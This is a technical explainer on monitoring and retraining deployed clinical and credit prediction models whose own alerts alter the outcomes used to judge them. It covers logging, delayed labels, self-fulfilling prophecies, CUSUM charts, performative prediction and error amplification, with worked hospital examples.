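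## Monitoring a system that changes the outcomes it is judged by

Once the hypothetical hospital shows the model's alerts on every ward, its records are no longer a reliable test of the model, because each outcome now depends on how ill the patient was, whether the model flagged them, and what the nurses and doctors did next. The hospital can partly separate these influences later, but only with data it saved at the time.

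### What to log

Each prediction should leave one row in a log. The row for a patient on a Tuesday morning might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 40 values as the system received them at 8:00, lactate missing | Finding faults in the data feed |
| Prediction | 20% risk, flagged | Checking calibration |
| Model version | 1.3, threshold last changed on 4 May | Separating changes in the model from changes in patients |
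| Seen or hidden | Shown, nurse opened it at 8:12 | Finding alerts that could not have had an effect |
| Action | Doctor examined the patient at 8:40 and ordered fluids | Explaining changes in outcomes |
| Outcome | Stayed well, label final at discharge on Friday | Measuring performance |

The log should also list patients who never got a score. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. If doctors used it only for difficult cases, or too early in a stay, its live precision would describe only those uses.

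Actions are the hardest part to record, because a nurse who looks in on a patient more often may leave no trace in the database. Even with a complete record, comparing opened with unopened alerts doesn't show what effect the alerts have, because nurses probably open alerts faster for patients they are already worried about.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. The parts of a system often run on different computers, and each keeps its own log. The logs can be joined later if each prediction has an identifier that every log records. Some use isn't logged at all, such as when employees ask an AI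 service work questions through a personal account.

The model version matters most when another company controls the model. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 took the same radiology exam twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer to 25.5% of the questions. Some of those differences may be random, since a language model can answer the same question differently twice in a row. A team can distinguish random variation from changes in the model by running each case in a fixed set several times a month.

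### Labels that arrive late or never

The hospital records a deterioration soon after it happens but counts a patient as having stayed well only at discharge, so bad outcomes get their final labels earlier than good ones.

Suppose the bank that predicts defaults within 90 days reviews a month's loans when they are 45 days old. If it counts only loans with a final label, all of them are defaults, because no loan can count as good before day 90. If it treats the rest as good, the default rate looks far too low. The bank should compare these loans with earlier ones at the same age. If 1% of loans have usually defaulted by day 45, it should expect about 10 defaults among 1,000 loans, and 20 would be a clear warning six weeks before the last labels arrive.

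Other labels never arrive. Suppose 1,500 people apply to the bank each month and it refuses the 500 with the highest predicted risk. Of the 1,000 it accepts, 50 default. Of the 500 it refuses, 75 would have defaulted, but the bank can't observe this because it never lent to them. If the accepted borrowers consist of a safer half with a 2% default rate and a riskier half with an 8% rate, the model's AUC is 0.66 among them and 0.69 among all applicants. More seriously, the bank would go on refusing applicants like these even if they became much safer. Verification bias is a similar problem in medical research, where a test result influences who gets the biopsy that would show whether the test was right.

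The bank can estimate the default rate among applicants it would refuse by lending to a random 5% of them, or 300 people a year. The estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points. About 45 of the 300 would default, which would cost the bank money and may leave those borrowers worse off than if they had been refused. Smaller loans would reduce the harm, but people may repay them at a different rate.

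### What to watch

Some warning signs appear the same day and others take weeks. Most of them also have a harmless explanation:

| What to watch | When available | Possible fault | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Same day | A laboratory changes its units | Flu season |
| Predictions | Same day | A broken input doubles the share of patients flagged | A ward for sicker patients opens |
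| Actions | Within hours | Nurses start to ignore alerts | Doctors are already treating the patients |
| Calibration | After discharge | The model overestimates risk | Treatment prevents the deteriorations |
| Outcomes | After discharge | Acting on alerts harms patients | Other hospitals send sicker patients |

Inputs are the easiest to monitor and produce the most false alarms. If the hospital tests 40 inputs every month at the usual 5% level, about two will look abnormal even in an ordinary month. The tests can also flag changes too small to matter. With 4,200 admissions a month and a standard deviation of 18 years in patients' ages, a change of seven months in the average age would be statistically significant, though it would hardly affect anyone's risk. The hospital should therefore decide how large a change would matter and ignore smaller ones, even if they are statistically significant.

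A model can become less accurate even when its inputs stay steady. For example, new treatment guidelines can change what happens to patients whose recorded values look the same as before. The AUC can also stay steady while the predicted probabilities become inaccurate. In a study that Guan and colleagues describe, seven models for acute kidney injury kept ranking patients about equally well for nine years, but their calibration got worse as the frequency of kidney injury and its relation to the inputs changed.

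### The hospital's figures after launch

These signals are harder to interpret once people act on the predictions. The table compares the hypothetical hospital's backtest with three possible first years. In one, staff respond to alerts with treatment that halves flagged patients' risk. In another, staff decide flagged patients are beyond help and withhold care, which raises their risk to 30%. In the last, nobody acts on the alerts and a broken input makes the flags half as accurate.

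| | Backtest | Alerts help | Staff withhold care | Model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Precision | 20% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Brier score | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.051 | 0.048 |

For a model that only flags or doesn't flag, the AUC is

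$$\frac{1 + \text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}{2}.$$

When alerts help, the model flags 500 of the 2,000 patients who deteriorate (25%) and 4,500 of the 48,000 who stay well (9.4%), so its AUC is 0.58. If staff withhold care from flagged patients, the AUC is 0.71. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would switch it off after it had prevented 500 deteriorations, but would be satisfied with it if its flags had led to harm for 500 extra patients.

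The Brier score moves in the right direction, but mostly because the rate of deterioration changed. In the good year, predicting the average rate of 4% for everybody would score 0.038, slightly better than the model. Teams often compare a Brier score with this baseline, which would again make the helpful model look bad.

Precision is 10% whether the alerts help or the model fails, but the deterioration rate among unflagged patients can help distinguish the two. That rate stays at 3.3% if the alerts help and rises to 4.4% if the flags have become less accurate, because the model then misses more patients. The hospital has about 3,750 unflagged patients a month, enough to notice the difference within a month or two. A bad flu season could also raise the rate, so a rise doesn't prove that the model has failed.

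These figures also create bad incentives. A contract that linked a vendor's fee to live precision would pay the vendor more if nurses ignored the alerts. Participants in NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law as a difficulty for monitoring.

### When a harmful model looks accurate

In small-cell lung cancer, doctors use prognostic scores to avoid giving burdensome treatment to patients they don't expect it to help. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when a model used this way can do harm and still look accurate.

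"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" calls a model harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes under the new treatment policy than under the old one, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after launch. In its main example, a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only patients with good predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit more from it.

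To illustrate the effect on the AUC, suppose the centre sees 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Suppose also that radiotherapy raises survival from 30% to 50% for fast-growing tumours but doesn't change it for slow-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
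| AUC | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients survive to six months, and the model looks better because its use has widened the gap between the groups. In numerical experiments by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

The AUC can rise when a system helps patients and fall when it harms them. If the centre had treated nobody before, treating the patients with the better prognosis could help them and so widen the gap. Now suppose the invented hospital used to check every patient often, and after launch it checks unflagged patients less. If their risk rises from 3.3% to 5%, another 750 patients deteriorate and the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.61. The hospital can interpret a change in AUC only if it knows which patients got more care and which got less.

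**Calibration before and after launch.** The researchers also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch was useless for treatment decisions. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of deteriorating. If it is right both times, 20% of the group deteriorate under both the old treatment policy and the new one. Either the group's treatment didn't change, or the change didn't affect the share who deteriorated.

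These results apply to a narrow setting in which the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and its threshold alone decides who gets treatment. They also assume that either everybody or nobody got the treatment before launch, and that the mix of patients stays the same. In most hospitals, doctors already treat some patients on their own judgement, and a group with a predicted risk of 20% contains many kinds of patient. If alerts helped some of them and harmed as many others, the predictions for that group would stay calibrated even though the launch had changed many outcomes.

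The example still shows that a good AUC after launch can't establish that a model is safe. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that monitoring guidance from American and European regulators concentrates on predictive performance, which would miss such a model. They recommend a trial that gives randomly selected caregivers access to the model. Comparing patients' outcomes before and after launch gives weaker evidence, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

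### Watching only untreated patients

One apparent remedy is to judge the model only on patients who got no extra treatment, because treatment hasn't altered their outcomes. Suppose the hospital's doctors treat 90% of flagged patients, and which ones they miss depends only on how busy they are. The untreated patients would then look like this:

| | All patients, no alerts | Untreated patients after launch |
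|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 5,000 | 500 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 1,000 | 100 |
| Other patients | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Precision | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 6% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The model hasn't changed, but its sensitivity and AUC have fallen sharply because most flagged patients are missing from the calculation. Precision is a conditional measure, calculated only among patients who got the same prediction, so it is unaffected by how many of them are left. The same is true of calibration at a given predicted risk.

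*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) proves that a hospital can monitor conditional measures using only untreated patients if either of two assumptions holds.

**Conditional exchangeability** means that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. It holds if busy doctors miss flagged patients at random, but not if they skip the patients who look well. If only 8% of the skipped patients deteriorate, the precision will appear to be 8% instead of 20%. The hospital can rely on a weaker assumption by comparing patients who also share the same age, diagnosis or other recorded factors that influence doctors, but it can't adjust for impressions that doctors didn't record.

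**Time-constant selection bias** is the assumption that doctors may pick patients by impressions like that, but the resulting error stays the same over time. Here the error is 12 percentage points. If the true risk rises from 20% to 25%, the observed figure should rise from 8% to 13%, so the hospital measures the change correctly even though both levels are wrong. The assumption fails if doctors start choosing differently, for instance because they no longer trust the model. The hospital can't confirm either assumption from its records.

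### The cumulative-sum chart

To detect a change quickly, Feng and colleagues adapted the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which factories have used since the 1950s. The chart adds up small errors until the total is too large to be chance. In a simple version, let $p_i$ be the risk expected for untreated patient $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 otherwise. After $t$ patients, the chart shows

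$$C(t) = \max_{s \le t}\left|\sum_{i=s}^{t}(y_i - p_i)\right|.$$

The chart takes the maximum total over starting points $s$ because nobody knows when a change began.

For a patient with an expected risk of 20%, a deterioration adds 0.8 to the sum and staying well subtracts 0.2. Over 100 such patients, the sum typically moves about 4 up or down if the true risk is still 20%. If the true risk has risen to 30%, the sum rises by about 10 on average.

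The chart raises an alarm when $C(t)$ passes a limit. To set the limit, a computer repeatedly simulates outcomes for the actual series of patients, assuming the model still works, and records how high $C(t)$ rises by chance. The limit keeps the probability of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period at a chosen level, such as 10%. Because the simulation uses the patients who actually went untreated, the limit adjusts when doctors begin to treat more of the flagged patients.

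The method needs an initial group of patients from a time when the model's performance was stable. If that group is too small, the false alarm rate exceeds the chosen level.

In simulations, the chart detected a loss of calibration more often than the alternatives when doctors had low or medium trust in the model. When trust was high, it did about as well as a slower Bayesian method. A chart of the overall error rate that ignored treatment raised far too many false alarms after doctors began to rely on the model more.

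Detection generally took longer when doctors trusted the model more. In the invented hospital, it takes about ten weeks to accumulate 100 untreated flagged patients if doctors treat 90% of those flagged, and two years if they treat 99%. Trust mattered less in a simulation where the model had also become inaccurate for low-risk patients, because most of them remain untreated.

### Weighting the patients who remain

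The hospital can supplement conditional measures by weighting each untreated patient by one divided by the probability of going untreated. If doctors leave 10% of flagged patients untreated, each of those patients counts as ten. The 100 deteriorations among them count as 1,000, and the sensitivity returns to 40%.

The hospital has to estimate these probabilities from how doctors behave, and errors in them carry over into the result. Weighting works worst when doctors follow the model most closely, because few flagged patients then go untreated and each one has a large weight. If doctors treat 99% of 5,000 flagged patients, 50 remain and each counts as 100. About ten of them deteriorate, so one more deterioration raises the estimated total by 100. In Feng and colleagues' 2024 simulation with high trust in the model, a weighted chart never detected the loss of calibration, even with the true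 probabilities.

The 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues uses the readmission model in 12 simulated settings to compare six monitoring methods with a naive chart that ignores treatment. The naive chart was the fastest to detect the change when risk changed for all patients, partly because treatment had already lowered the model's precision. In other settings it was among the slowest.

Checking whether any group's predictions were too extreme detected faults more reliably than tracking weighted precision, and it required no weights. But its alarms are harder to interpret, because a model that was poorly calibrated from the start can also trigger them. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the model had gone wrong about patients who got a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the model had gone wrong about patients who didn't, because randomisation left fewer of them to observe.

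### Comparing with a withheld group

If the hospital hides a random tenth of its alerts, it doesn't have to guess how doctors choose, though hiding alerts that work harms some patients. Each flagged patient with a hidden alert then represents ten flagged patients, so the weights are known exactly. Doctors still treat these patients using their own judgement, and their outcomes show how accurate the model is under ordinary care.

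Comparing the two groups also helps to separate a fault in the model from a fault in the response:

| Deteriorations, alerts hidden | Deteriorations, alerts shown | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | The model and the response both work as they did at launch |
| 20% | 20% | The flags are still accurate, but alerts no longer help |
| 10% | 5% | The flags are less accurate, but treatment still halves the risk |
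| 20% | 30% | Acting on the alerts harms patients |

With 125 hidden alerts per quarter, the hospital would usually notice a fall from 20% to 10% in the first column within one quarter, but would rarely notice a fall to 17%. Even with a full year's data, it can't reliably detect a benefit smaller than about five percentage points. Spillover between the two groups can also distort the comparison.

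### Drift alarms in use

Most research on monitoring proposes methods. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2025) proposes a way to set limits for charts that detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that continuously checks whether a system's expected loss has exceeded an agreed limit.

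Much less evidence comes from real use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review based on searches of four databases, included only 18 studies of medical AI after development. Direct evidence from live monitoring was limited and came disproportionately from radiology. The searches didn't systematically cover company documents or hospitals' internal reports, which may contain much of the experience with alarms.

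A 2024 test by Feng and colleagues shows how hard an alarm can be to interpret. They used 2,434 real records from the University of California, San Francisco, to simulate monitoring a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The model was trained on data from patients treated between January 2018 and May 2019, and monitoring began in December 2019. The cumulative-sum chart and the Bayesian method both raised alarms in late 2020.

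By then the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and some patients had been exposed to the virus. The charts couldn't show which of these caused the alarm. The researchers had also allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, so it might have been due to chance, though a real change is more plausible in that year.

Even a well-designed chart can produce many false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose a hospital group monitors 100 models for a year and ten of them develop a fault. If its charts detect 80% of the faults and raise false alarms for 10% of the other models, they will produce eight true alarms and nine false ones.

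A calibration chart can raise an alarm because the model's alerts are working. Suppose the hospital uses an ordinary calibration chart for all flagged patients, including those who get treatment. The model predicts a 20% risk, but only 10% deteriorate because treatment prevents the other cases. Over 200 patients, the running sum of observed minus predicted deteriorations falls by about 20, when chance would typically move it by 6. The chart will probably raise an alarm within a few weeks of launch.

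Participants in NIST's workshops said it was often unclear what to do when monitoring finds an anomaly. El Arab and colleagues similarly conclude that monitoring leads to action more readily when it is linked to a procedure for correcting problems. The hospital should write that procedure before launch and put the cheapest checks first:

1. Compare the live inputs with the source records, looking for missing values and changed units.
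2. Check whether anyone has changed the model, the threshold or the definition of the outcome.
3. Check whether staff respond to alerts differently than before.
4. Compare patients whose alerts were hidden with those whose alerts were shown.
5. Have doctors read a sample of recent charts.

If the alarm suggests that patients are coming to harm, the hospital should switch the alerts off while it investigates. It shouldn't refit the model until it knows the cause, because refitting on outcomes that treatment improved could make the model rate the sickest patients as low risk.

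## Retraining on data the system has influenced

Models go out of date, so the invented hospital will eventually want to refit its model on newer records. Suppose it does this after the first year with alerts. Treatment cut the flagged patients' risk of deterioration from 20% to 10% that year, so the refitted model predicts a 10% risk for similar patients. This is below the hospital's 15% alert threshold, so the new model stops flagging these patients, they no longer get the extra treatment, and their risk returns to 20%. The model refitted a year later flags them again.

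| Year | Predicted risk for the group | Alerts | Actual risk | Deteriorations in the whole hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Yes | 10% | 2,000 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 20% | 2,500 |
| 3 | 20% | Yes | 10% | 2,000 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 20% | 2,500 |

This is naive retraining, which means refitting a model on data its own predictions have influenced, without correcting for that influence. The first refit would pass the usual checks. On the first year's records, the new model is perfectly calibrated for this group and has a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the old one.

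This simplified example assumes that all 5,000 patients have the same risk, that each refit uses only the previous year's records, and that doctors give the extra treatment only when they see an alert. In a real hospital, risks would vary, some patients would stay above the threshold, and the swings would be smaller. Keeping the older records in the training data doesn't solve the problem in the example. The estimated risk then drifts down to about 15% and stays near that level, and the group gets alerts in only about half of the years.

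### Stable and optimal models

The theory of performative prediction explains when this kind of alternation stops. Perdomo and colleagues call $D(\theta)$, which links each model to the data that its use produces, the distribution map. A model's performative risk is its average loss on those data:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

The model appears twice in this formula because it makes the predictions and also affects the data. Retraining ignores the second effect. It takes the data that the current model $\theta_t$ produced and finds the best fit to them:

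$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it already fits the data it produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. The hospital has no stable model, since any prediction of 15% or more leads to an actual risk of 10%, and any lower prediction leads to 20%.

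Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, or how far they can shift when the model changes by one unit.
- $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high value means that the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from the best fit.
- $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.

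Each refit then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If the condition fails, or if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, retraining may never converge.

For the squared error of a single probability, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$, which means that changing the predicted risk by 10 percentage points must change the actual risk by less than 10 points. The hospital breaks this condition at its threshold, where raising the prediction from 14.9% to 15.1% lowers the actual risk by 10 points.

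Convergence can still be bad for patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat patients in proportion to their scores, a stable score might be about 30%. That score prompts half of the full treatment, which leaves the patient's risk at 30%, so the score looks perfectly accurate.

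For example, suppose a score of 60% prompts full treatment and lower scores prompt proportionally less. The actual risk is then $0.5 - \tfrac{2}{3}s$ for a score of $s$, so $\varepsilon$ is two-thirds and retraining converges. If the first score is the correct untreated risk of 50%, successive refits give scores of 17%, 39%, 24% and 34%, and the scores eventually settle at 30%.

| Score | Share of full treatment | Actual risk | Expected Brier score |
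|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (untreated risk) | 83% | 17% | 0.250 |
| 36% (performatively optimal) | 60% | 26% | 0.202 |
| 30% (performatively stable) | 50% | 30% | 0.210 |

"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. The 50% score is the safest for the patient, but it has the worst Brier score because it prompts treatment that prevents the event. Doctors may have good reasons to give less than full treatment, such as side effects, but to weigh those they need to know the untreated risk, which neither the stable nor the optimal model estimates.

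### Strong influence and outside drift

Retraining can converge even when predictions have a large effect. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose a video's actual watch time is $a + bf$, where $f$ is the predicted time, $a$ depends only on the video's quality, and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. Each refit then replaces $f$ with $a + bf$. If $a$ is 4 minutes and $b$ is 0.5, predictions that start at zero rise to 4, 6 and 7 minutes and approach 8, but if $b$ is 1.5, they grow without limit.

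Hardt's remedy is to add a penalty of strength $\delta$ on large predictions, which changes the update to

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a + bf_t}{1+\delta}.$$

This converges whenever $|b| < 1 + \delta$. With $b = 1.5$ and $\delta = 1$, the prediction settles at 8 minutes, but the actual watch time is then 4 + 1.5 × 8 = 16 minutes. Every video's prediction is too low by the same factor, so the platform still ranks the videos correctly by quality. The ranking can fail if $b$ varies between videos, for instance if prominent display helps music videos more than lectures. A hospital that needs accurate probabilities would have to correct such a model before using it.

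Two successive refits are enough to estimate the feedback. In the example without a penalty, the predictions change by 4 minutes and then by 2, so $b$ is 2/4 = 0.5, and the platform can calculate the stable prediction of 8 minutes without more refits. This method requires large samples, and the ratio no longer equals $b$ if something else, such as viewers' tastes, changes between the refits.

In practice, the world usually changes too. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of an ageing population, which alters a hospital's data whether or not the hospital uses a model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat the data in each round $t$ as a mixture,

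$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t,$$

where $P_t$ is the part that the model doesn't influence and $\alpha_t$ is its share. The condition for retraining relaxes to

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{(1-\alpha_{\min})\beta},$$

where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest such share in any round. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 1.5, for example, the original condition fails, but the new one holds as long as more than a third of the data in every round is free of the model's influence.

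Outside drift also moves the stable model, so retraining has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss is at most a constant plus an amount proportional to how far the stable model moves. In a simulation based on credit records, a larger share of outside data reduced the extra loss when that data came from a fixed distribution, but increased it when the distribution jumped at random each round. Frequent retraining therefore works well for slow drift but poorly for erratic changes.

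These results come from mathematics and simulations, not live systems. *Performative Prediction made practical*, from ICLR Blogposts, points out that most work in this field relies on strict assumptions that make the methods hard to apply.

### Retraining that hides risks

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) explains naive retraining in causal terms. Before launch, a patient's inputs are related to the outcome only through illness and ordinary care. After launch, the score also affects treatment, which creates a second path from inputs to outcome. A naive refit, which ignores this change, mixes the two paths.

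They proved that, in their setting, repeated naive updates either produce a score that predicts its own effect or make the score alternate endlessly between two values. The patient with the stable score of 30% illustrates the first result, and the hospital illustrates the second. They also found that a better-fitting model can perform worse after an update. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain that a more accurate score helps direct treatment to the right patients, which distorts the next training set more.

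A refit can also get the effect of a particular input wrong. QRISK3 scores a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease, and one of its inputs is high blood pressure. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe drugs that lower the patient's blood pressure and risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that refitting the score on these patients would make it underestimate how dangerous high blood pressure is.

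A hospital's other models can also distort the data. *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, summarises a simulation study by researchers at Mount Sinai. If a sepsis model saves lives, the records will mislead anyone who later trains a model to predict death. The study also found that retraining could improve a model at first and then make it worse. The invented hospital's log should therefore record every alert that doctors saw, including alerts from other systems.

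### Retraining that repeats errors

In these cases, treatment makes correct warnings look wrong. False alarms can also look correct when the label is a doctor's judgement, because a doctor who trusts a false alarm may record it as a diagnosis. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) found in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that false positives increase when clinicians trust an imperfect model and builders later retrain it on the resulting records.

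The more doctors trust a model's predictions, the more its errors can grow with retraining. Suppose a model wrongly flags 4% of healthy patients, and doctors accept half of these false alarms. The records then list 2% of healthy patients as ill. If the next model learns those mistakes and adds its usual 4%, it will wrongly flag 6%. The next two versions will flag 7% and 7.5%, and the rate will approach 8%. If doctors accept 90% of false alarms, the rate will approach 40%. A real model probably wouldn't learn every mistake, so these figures are likely too high. Testing the model against recorded diagnoses would miss the problem, because the test labels contain the same mistakes. The hospital could catch it by having doctors diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing the predictions.

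More frequent updates give such errors more chances to build up. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) consider updates essential for handling drift but warn that they can amplify a model's errors unless developers work to prevent it.

Retraining can also amplify a bias already in the data. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) simulated models that learn from internet data partly labelled by their own earlier versions. Each round added 5,000 examples to the training set. In the image experiments, the latest model labelled either 50% or 80% of the new examples, and the rest had human labels.

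In one experiment, half of all images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.3 percentage points when it labelled half of the new images, and by 0.8 points when it labelled 80%. Its overall accuracy improved by 1.6 to 2.4 points over the same period, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the rise in dog labels.

A second experiment used photographs of activities, such as cooking, in which most of the people were women. Human labellers marked 70% of the people as female. The first model marked 90% as female, and after 16 rounds of retraining this rose to 95% or 97%, depending on the share of model-labelled images. Most of the bias was therefore present before any retraining. For activities in which most people were men, the bias towards labelling people as male grew.

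How a model chooses its labels makes a large difference to how skewed the next training set becomes. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a set of ambiguous hospital photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors. A model that always picks the most likely label will label everyone a nurse and increase the skew, whereas one that picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned will keep the share of nurses at two-thirds.

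Taori and Hashimoto tested this with GPT-2, an early language model, by counting quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. The model generated 80% of the new texts. The average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds when the model searched for the most likely text, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it picked words partly at random.

They also proved a limit on the total bias. If each model's outputs differ from its training data by at most $\delta$, the bias never exceeds

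$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta,$$

where $m$ is the number of new human-labelled examples per round and $k$ is the number of model-labelled ones. When the model labels 80% of the new examples, the limit is five times $\delta$. An initial error of 1 point could then grow to no more than 5 points, but for the first gender model's error of 20 points the limit is 100 points, which is no help. The simulations assume that nobody corrects the model's labels, so amplification may be slower where people do.

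### Four ways to update

A hospital that suspects its model is out of date has four main options:

| Option | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | No new contamination, and nobody loses an alert | Gets worse as patients and care change |
| Retrain naively | Cheap, and uses all the recent data | Underestimates risk where treatment works |
| Model the effect of treatment | Uses all the recent data, and nobody loses an alert | Needs full treatment records and assumptions that are hard to test |
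| Train on a withheld group | Shows the risk without alerts directly | Some patients miss alerts that could help them |

Keeping the old model is a reasonable default until there is evidence of drift, especially if an update would need a regulator's approval. Naive retraining is safe when predictions barely affect outcomes. For example, a forecast of how many beds a hospital will need tonight doesn't change how many people fall ill.

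**Modelling the treatment.** Suppose doctors gave early treatment to 10% of the high-risk group before launch and to 90% afterwards. After launch, 9% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients deteriorate, or about 10% overall. To estimate the risk without alerts, the builders apply these rates to the old treatment pattern: 0.1 × 9% + 0.9 × 21% = 19.8%. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, a model of the risk without deployment is performatively stable, which means that correct retraining leaves it unchanged. However, the model doesn't minimise performative risk.

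The calculation, like monitoring based only on untreated patients, fails if doctors choose whom to treat using signs they don't record. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that records can usually solve this, because even a complete list of treatments doesn't show which ones the score prompted.

Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that removing possibly confounded outcomes could reduce contamination. This is simpler than modelling the treatment but has a similar weakness. If the hospital drops every patient doctors treated after an alert, the remaining high-risk patients are those the doctors thought did not need treatment.

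### Training on a withheld group

Random selection avoids this problem. If the hospital hides a random tenth of its alerts, it can train on the 45,000 unflagged patients and the 500 patients whose alerts were hidden, counting each of the 500 ten times. This assumes that the alerts don't affect the care of unflagged patients.

The withheld group must be large enough to prevent the alternation from starting again. If the true risk is 20%, an estimate from 500 hidden alerts has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the chance that it falls below the 15% threshold is well under 1%. With only 50, that chance is about 19%. Even 500 patients would include only about 100 deteriorations, too few to relearn how 40 inputs combine to produce high risk. The hospital could instead keep the old model's ranking and correct only its probabilities, or combine withheld patients from several years.

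Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend choosing the withheld patients as close as possible to the update, so that the data are recent. They also studied how the total cost of this strategy grows with $N$, the number of patients per year. Cost here means the adverse events beyond those that would occur with a perfect score. Suppose the hospital updates its model about $N^b$ times a year and withholds about $N^a$ patients for each update. There are three main costs:

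- Withheld patients don't benefit from the score, which costs about $N^{a+b}$.
- Small training groups make the score less accurate. Its squared error falls in proportion to $1/N^a$, so the cost across all patients is about $N^{1-a}$.
- The score gets out of date between updates, which costs about $N^{1-b}$.

The largest of these grows most slowly when all three exponents are equal, which happens at $a = b = 1/3$. The total loss is then proportional to $N^{2/3}$. With eight times as many patients, the total loss is four times as large, so the loss per patient halves. If the hospital never updates the score, or retrains it naively, the total loss grows at least in proportion to $N$, because a score that stays wrong harms the average patient by a fixed amount.

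The proof assumes that the true risk drifts substantially but gradually, that patients are independent and arrive at a steady rate, and that harm is proportional to the score's squared error. Updates must also become more frequent as $N$ grows. If the interval between updates is fixed, the total harm under the withheld-group strategy also grows in proportion to $N$, though it approaches that of an ideal strategy that could observe untreated outcomes without withholding anything. The result applies to very large populations, so it doesn't prove that withholding is the least harmful option for a particular hospital.

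### The size of the group and the ethical objection

For a real score, the best group size depends on how quickly accuracy improves with more data. If $n$ of $N$ patients are withheld, the total cost is

$$k_1 n + k_2(n)(N-n),$$

where $k_1$ is the average cost for a patient without a score and $k_2(n)$ is the average cost for a patient whose score was trained on $n$ withheld patients. A larger group adds to the first term but lowers $k_2(n)$.

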